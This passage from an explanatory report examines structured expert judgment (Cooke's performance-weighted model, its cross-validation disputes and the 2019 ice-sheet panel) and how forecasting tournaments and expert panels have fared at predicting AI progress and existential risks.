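Finally, the model multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The table shows three experts with a cut-off of 0.05.

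| True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

The third expert gave the narrowest ranges, but they didn't help her because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more.

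### Where to set the cut-off

The model needs a cut-off so that, over many questions, experts do best by reporting what they believe. The theory does not determine its value. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists three common choices. The analyst can use a conventional value such as 0.05 or 0.01, set the cut-off low enough to include every expert, or choose the value that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

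The last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. This is a concern because the average of several people's estimates is usually more accurate than the best individual's. Cooke replies that the smaller group already captures what the experts with no weight know, and that the answers of those experts still help set the range of possible values. An agency that is not convinced can use a lower cut-off, so that more experts receive weight.

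The model averages the experts' whole probability distributions, which gives different results from averaging their three values. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of these ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities. On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 middle estimates was 533, but the midpoint of the averaged distributions was close to the true answer of 200, with or without performance weighting.

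Averaging experts' full distributions instead of their middle estimates may improve accuracy more than weighting the experts does. Over 570 seed questions, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that the plain average of the experts' middle estimates typically had 1.46 times the error of the midpoint of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted midpoint. By these figures, an agency that averages distributions and ignores track records gets most of the improvement, and weighting them by performance would reduce the remaining error by about 11%.

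### What the professional studies found

Cooke and his colleagues have made the data from decades of these panels public. The early studies in this Delft database varied in size, from 4 to 77 experts and from 5 to 55 seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were generally better funded and more uniform than the early ones. The clients for these later studies included the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security.

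Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that under a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that most were poor at judging their own uncertainty. This is a strong reason to test experts before using their ranges, whatever an agency then does with the results.

When the researchers scored the combined forecasts on the same questions that had set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. Its score, the product of calibration and information, was typically 3.4 times as high. This test is easy to pass because the cut-off was chosen to do well on those questions.

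A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. Colson and Cooke held out a fifth of each study's seed questions, in every possible combination, so a study with ten seed questions gave 45 ways to hold out two. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. But its typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

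Performance weighting's remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, it outperformed equal weighting in 42. Its calibration score on held-out questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both were close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average, but the performance-weighted forecasts were considerably more informative. An agency can therefore expect performance weighting to give narrower ranges, but not more reliable ones.

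Two held-out questions are barely enough to show whether someone's ranges are too narrow, so this test probably makes performance weighting look better than it is. When Colson and Cooke held out half of the questions, performance weighting won in 22 of the 33 studies, although the weights were then also based on fewer answers. In a San Diego study, performance weighting won on the questions used to set the weights but lost on held-out questions, however many were held out.

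The advantage of performance weighting depended mainly on how well calibrated the panel's best expert was. In the 49 studies, performance weighting scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high otherwise. The numbers of experts and seed questions mattered less. If no expert scores above 0.5, an agency loses little by weighting everyone equally.

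### The dispute over cross-validation

Robert Clemen of Duke University was the first to ask how the model performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008), he also asked whether it gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. He tested performance by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and scoring the forecast for the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

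Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that this method is biased against performance weighting. Removing a question takes a failure off the records of the experts who answered it badly, so the new weights give those experts too much influence on that same question.

Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives it an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two have equally good records, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. After ten tosses, the combination looks nearly 90 times worse than it is.

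Cooke instead took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each study's seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, returned to removing one question at a time. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng covered 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two kinds of weighting. Both beat the best single expert. Lin and Cheng questioned whether seed questions were worth the extra effort. Colson and Cooke object that this analysis has the same bias as Clemen's, and that its figures differ from those of the model's standard software.

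The largest check used every possible division of the seed questions in 62 older studies, and performance weighting performed better in 45 of them. Cooke invented the model and wrote or co-wrote much of the favourable evidence, but critics have had the same data since 2008. Holding out a fifth of the questions creates some of the bias he complained of, which would make the model look worse than it is. The evidence that the model has an advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large that advantage is.

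Clemen's point about honesty is part of a deeper disagreement about whether to score answers individually or as a set. The classical model scores them as a set, so, unlike the Brier score, it can't guarantee that honesty is the best policy on each one. Cooke thinks this drawback is worth accepting. He imagines two forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, 100 at each of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster says. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more.

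The second forecaster is badly calibrated, but she gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 on the simple scale. Cooke considers this a flaw in such scores. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer her forecasts, because they are always on the right side of 50%. Calibration matters more when an analyst feeds experts' probabilities into a larger risk model, which is a common use of Cooke's panels. A regulator that must distinguish dangerous products from safe ones might reasonably prefer the Brier score.

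### Are the differences between experts random?

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this in the 49 panels by randomly shuffling the real experts' answers to each seed question among made-up experts, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences between the real experts were due to luck or tiredness, the shuffled panels should have looked much like the real ones.

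Shuffling answers among a panel's experts tends to lower the average calibration score if some of the experts are consistently good, since it mixes their answers with other people's overconfident ones. The real panel's average was above the median of its shuffled versions in 42 of the 49 studies. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The researchers estimate that random differences could still explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

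This is better evidence of lasting differences between experts than the held-out tests, because it uses all the seed questions at once and doesn't depend on a formula for combining experts' answers. It is weaker evidence of what those differences are. Some experts may simply give wider ranges than others, in which case a little training in probability might help as much as weighting.

### Do the seed questions resemble the real ones?

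The model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane rank types of seed question by how plausible this assumption is for each. The best seed questions are about future values in the same subject as the real question. If the real question is what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed question would be about the vaccination figures in an official report due next month. Questions about past values in a related subject are a last resort.

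For new hazards, organisers may have to fall back on test questions from neighbouring fields. One panel had to judge the effects of a parasite on a species of oyster that it had only recently reached. There were no data on that parasite in that oyster, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how well experts apply their knowledge to neighbouring fields.

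The form of the question also matters. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other. They recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. They also recommend using at least 15 seed questions, instead of the original eight to ten, if the experts have a full day.

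Suitable test questions can be hard to find. In a case study, Hemming and colleagues asked 58 experts, divided into eight groups, 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Although the reef is heavily monitored, the researchers struggled to find questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months.

Only 23 of the 58 experts were statistically accurate. Performance weighting raised the typical group's combined score from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60 when the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result. The typical group's calibration did not improve, and some groups' best estimates became less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues call the gain modest and warn that it is not guaranteed. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because they scored the groups on the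 same questions that set the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi accept that good seed questions take work. They advise having a specialist on the team and thinking of each real question as an experiment that nobody can carry out. This often brings to mind a similar experiment that somebody has carried out but not yet published. The advice is sensible for toxicology or engineering but helps less with an engineered pandemic, for which no similar experiment exists.

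### The ice-sheet panel of 2019

One of the model's most prominent uses was in forecasting sea-level rise. Coastal planners have to decide how high to build, but computer models can't yet predict how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will flow into the ocean. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, asked 22 specialists instead (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019).

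The experts met in 2018 at two separate two-day workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, and answered identical questions. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions, which was how many millimetres Greenland would add to sea level if the world warmed by 5 °C by 2100. The experts gave separate 5%, 50% and 95% values for snowfall, meltwater and ice flowing into the sea. They also judged how these processes depend on one another, since a warm century could speed up several at once. Allowing for this dependence raised the estimates by about 15%.

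The team gave weight only to experts whose calibration score was above 0.01. The table shows how much the panel expected the ice sheets to add to sea level by 2100.

| Warming | Middle estimate | 95% value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers brought the 95% value for 5 °C of warming to more than 2 metres. That was more than twice the upper value in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider a rise of over 2 metres this century. For 2200, their 95% value for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

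The 16 seed questions seemed to justify the weighting. In Cooke's published scores for 20 of the experts, performance weighting had a calibration score of 0.94, against 0.13 for equal weighting, and was also more informative. But the choice of experts was unstable. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out three seed questions each time, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100%.

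They conclude that such tests support the method in general but can't confirm the weights in any one panel. The instability would have been less severe with the 0.01 threshold, which shares the weight among more people. It is still a warning to planners, because seawall designs depend on the 95% value, which a few experts can change a great deal. No one will soon learn whether the panel was right. The seed questions could cover only things that someone had already measured, which excludes how ice sheets behave in a world 5 °C warmer.

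### Delphi and other methods

The oldest structured alternative is the Delphi method, from the mid-twentieth century. Experts give estimates, see an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity keeps senior or forceful people from dominating, as they can in methods that seek consensus through open discussion. Neither method needs seed questions, so both are easier to organise than Cooke's, but an agency using them cannot tell whether the experts have become more accurate or only come to agree.

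Cooke wants experts to agree beforehand on how to combine their answers, but they need not agree on the answers themselves. An agency can also combine discussion with weighting. Hemming and colleagues did this with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts made private estimates, discussed one another's reasons and then made final private estimates, which the researchers weighted afterwards. The earlier analysis of the same panel found that discussion and feedback had improved the judgements. The protocol usually ends by weighting the estimates equally, but researchers can also test the panel by adding seed questions.

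Researchers on AI risk have begun to use structured elicitation too, mainly for cyberattacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that used experts to translate AI systems' scores on hacking tests into estimates of risk, and it explores replacing the human panel with language models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains that simulated experts are appealing because elicitation is slow and expensive, and few people know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur. Some workshop participants doubted that simulated experts would handle such technical and novel questions well.

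*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models, using seed questions to decide how much to trust each model on each subject. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. They were most useful when some models were unreliable.

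A human panel on AI risk could also use seed questions, such as how a forthcoming model will score on a security test, and would have the answers within months. But many of the questions would concern the same few models, and the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. The panel would also need seed questions about how many criminals will use a model and how well their targets will defend themselves, since neither can be inferred from how well the model hacks a test system. It could perhaps draw these questions from unpublished incident reports.

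## Whether short-term accuracy carries over to technology risk

Cooke's panels work only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones. An agency that hires the winners of a forecasting tournament to advise it on new technology makes a stronger form of the same assumption. The tournaments that identified superforecasters asked mostly about political and economic events over the following months, while the agency wants to know about the effects, over decades, of machines and organisms that may not exist yet.

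Ordinary forecasting tournaments can't test whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-run technology risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that feedback on long-run risks arrives too slowly and that relevant short-run questions are hard to find. It proposes a new generation of tournaments that would keep scoring people on short-run questions while trying out ways to advance the long-run debates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a very large tournament of this kind in 2022.

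### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (One of the Forecasting Research Institute's own posts has the two numbers the wrong way round.) They answered 172 questions, some of which would close within two years and others not until 2030, 2050 or 2100. The tournament had four stages:

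1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The two groups worked together in mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its forecasts and arguments, then made its final forecasts.

The institute could not pay participants for accuracy about 2100, so it offered bonuses to those who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

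| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the relative gaps were similar. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general, rather than from anything particular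 to AI.

#### Why the debate failed

The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence would have moved closer together. Karger and his colleagues suspect that the participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and that this was easier when the risk of embarrassing feedback was further off. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But the first finding has a more charitable explanation, since someone who expects AI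 to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

There were also practical problems, which several participants described in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply from their dozen teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another wanted live calls because they had rarely changed their mind in a comment thread. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

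The experts who stayed were probably not typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Forecasters with good records don't all give low estimates of AI risk. One commenter noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the users of Metaculus, who had both done very well in a large public contest, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did.

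The estimates may depend on the format in which people give them. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds (such as one in a million) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect superforecasters and experts less. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of this effect would exceed the gap between the two groups. Nobody has a long enough record on such rare events to show which format gives more accurate answers.

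### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check the short-run forecasts, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

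These results moderately support selection by track record, because superforecasters who had earned their title on questions about world politics matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. The tournament therefore gives an agency good reason to choose either group over educated laypeople, but little basis for choosing between the two.

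An agency has some reason not to consult individual forecasters, because they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same about political experts twenty years earlier. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat trend extrapolation.

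#### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

The largest errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
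| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the gold medal in 2030.

On climate technology, the participants made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on both questions, even though both were in the experts' own field.

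The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This could mean that AI experts know their subject better than climate experts know theirs. A simpler explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, while superforecasters have learned to start from how slowly things usually change. Neither tendency suits every technology, so if this explanation is right, an agency that picks advisers by their results on one technology may be picking a general attitude that happened to suit it.

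#### No link with views on long-run risk

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, for example, that would have been some evidence for low estimates.

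A record of 38 questions is too short to rule out a weak link. If skill accounts for 2% of the variation in scores on a single question, the reliability of a 38-question score is about 0.44 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Luck then multiplies any correlation with skill by √0.44, or about 0.66. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero among 169 people. But a strong link would probably have shown up, and an agency would need a strong one to settle a dispute between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

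### AI forecasts since the tournament

The participants made those forecasts shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so they might have been surprised once and forecast better since. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer project that allows a check. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The project began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and surveys them about once a month.

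The panel has also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In one of the first surveys, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

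In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compares several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He estimates that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

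The table gives some of the forecasts behind these conclusions. Todd made the one about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it was higher than most people's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
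| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, about the equations that describe how fluids move. Todd names Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Denrell and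 Fang's reasoning about extreme forecasts implies that a regulator should check Schmidt's other predictions before hiring him because of this one.

Todd's comparison is informal. He chose the forecasts, was one of the people he was judging, and had argued in early 2025 that very capable AI could arrive by 2030. A median that turns out too low also doesn't by itself show that a group forecast badly, since a careful forecaster's median should be too low about half the time. But Todd is open about his own errors, and the misses on capabilities are nearly all in the same direction.

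Forecasters have sometimes done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey about five AI tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was far off only on Cybench, a hacking test, where it was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters had an advantage over the tournament's participants because they were predicting about one year ahead instead of three and knew that a new model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

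#### Forecasters who were too fast

"AI 2027", a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research, predicted faster progress than nearly anyone else expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked it against events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% after looking at data up to July 2026. Todd gives a range of 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts available.

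Some of the scenario's numbers were still too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so it is not quite comparable with the panel's medians.

#### Superforecasters change their minds

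By spring 2026, superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, had come close to experts in how much impact they expected from AI. The panel repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asks people to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters had raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as large a change as the experts' move from 7.86 to 8.06.

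On some questions, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. They expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did (2047 against 2050). The survey defined this as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

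In the Good Judgment Project, frequent updating predicted accuracy better than any other habit, and superforecasters seem to have kept it. It may be the part of their skill that carries over best to technology risk. Frequent updating also means that a forecaster's 2022 score is a poor guide to whether they now underestimate the pace of AI progress.

AI nearly reached even the updated year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

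Superforecasters also underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. In another survey, they expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many of them thought the benchmark's design favoured AI. The problem of transfer also applies to AI forecasters. They have since matched the accuracy of the best people on traditional questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers still have to learn how this accuracy declines on other kinds of question.

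### Does skill belong to a subject?

One reading of this record is that forecasting skill is specific to a subject, so an agency should ignore how well its AI advisers predict elections. The experts' lead on the four AI outcomes supports this, as does a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

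Good overall calibration can hide a bias like that. Suppose a platform gives a 10% chance to each of 10,000 events, 200 of which concern a new technology. If 25% of those 200 happen and 10% of the others do, then 10.3% of all the events happen, and the platform looks almost perfectly calibrated. A regulator who relied on it for that technology would underestimate the chances by more than half. Anyone using a platform's record should therefore ask for its calibration on the relevant subject.

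But the study measured the forecasts of whole crowds, so it can't show whether the people who are best at one subject are also best at another, which an agency choosing individuals needs to know. In the Good Judgment Project, the people who forecast best on one region or type of question were often the best on others, though all within world politics. Superforecasters also matched the experts on the 38 questions, which would not be expected if skill were entirely specific to a subject.

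#### Four surprises or one

The AI results also contain less evidence than they seem to. On each of the four outcomes, the experts gave the truth between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence, 65 to 1, that the experts understood AI better. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If the four count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to the typical one of about 3 to 1, which luck could easily produce.

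The later forecasts make bad luck a less convincing explanation. By 2025 everyone on the panel had seen several years of rapid progress, yet most still expected too little. Todd writes that a big reason for his own early errors was that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the new rate would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That compromise was reasonable at the time, and a forecaster trained to expect a return to the average would have made it too.

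#### The advantage of always having been bullish

A scoreboard of AI forecasts from 2022 to 2026 would rank forecasters largely by how much progress they expected. The public would be near the bottom and "AI 2027" would be near the top. Someone who understood why the models were improving would do well, but so would someone who always expects technology to advance quickly, and readers couldn't tell the two apart by their scores. If progress slowed down, the forecaster who always expects fast progress would keep making the same forecasts and drop to the bottom.

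An agency could distinguish accurate forecasters from merely bullish ones by looking at questions on which the bullish answer was wrong. The climate questions are one example. The economy is another, since Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. A forecaster who predicted both this and the jump in mathematics has shown more than enthusiasm. Similarly, sceptics should get little credit for predicting no large effect on employment if they predict no change on every question.

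### Capabilities and harm

Even a perfect record on what AI can do would leave a regulator short of what it needs. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous capability) × P(catastrophe, given that capability)

A forecast of AI catastrophe can be split into the chance that a dangerous capability arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Track records on AI so far mostly concern the first. Suppose a superforecaster gives the capability a 30% chance and catastrophe a 7% chance if it arrives, for a total of about 2%, while an expert gives 60% and 20%, for a total of 12%. If the capability does arrive, the expert will have forecast it better. The superforecaster should then move to 7% and the expert to 20%, so they will still disagree by a factor of nearly three. Nothing that has happened by then will show which of these two estimates is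 more accurate.

The panel's answers suggest that people's views on how fast AI will progress are separate from their views on its effects. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected somewhat faster progress than experts, but they were also more optimistic about the results. About 70% of them thought that AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI broadly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed about what would happen later.

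The Forecasting Research Institute studied that dispute with 22 people. The worried group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched together for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

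The two groups agreed much more about a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm could come. This makes forecasts of the speed of AI progress more relevant to the risk than they first appear, and the sceptics' errors about speed count more against their view.

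In biology, AI capability is more closely linked to harm. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected it after 2030, but it had happened by early 2025. A health agency that had planned around those forecasts would have lost five years of preparation. But the forecasters' error about the date is little help in judging how many people would try to misuse such a system, or whether safeguards would stop them.

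### What the 2030 questions can settle

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes in 2030. The questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from sun and wind, spending on computer research, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. The answers will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. No other tournament of this size has paired superforecasters and experts on technology over a period that long, and even FFI's Norwegian questions had an average horizon of only about a year and a half.

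The answers will also help show whether the superforecasters' trouble with AI was a one-off surprise. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

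Questions like this have a weakness because somebody's opinion determines the outcome. The panel's question about artificial general intelligence has it too, since the answer depends on whether more than half of the panellists agree that such intelligence exists. Such wording can confuse even the organisers. The institute had to correct its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had presented predictions of what panellists would later say as probabilities of the events themselves.

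The 2030 questions can do very little to settle the dispute about extinction. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were spread evenly over the years to 2100, someone who put it at 12% would give eight safe years a probability of 98.7%, and someone who put it at 2.13% would give them 99.8%. Reaching 2030 safely would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.01 to 1. People who expect the danger only after 2030 would not have to change their estimates at all.

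Forecasts of smaller harms could provide a more useful record, because they at least concern harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the questions in the panel's ninth survey. The panel forecast cybercrime losses, a smaller-scale harmful event involving AI, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, as well as a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Cybercrime losses change every year, so a regulator could learn within a few years which forecasters understand how people misuse AI and how well defences hold up. Those forecasters might still be wrong about an unprecedented disaster.

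## AI systems as advisers with a track record

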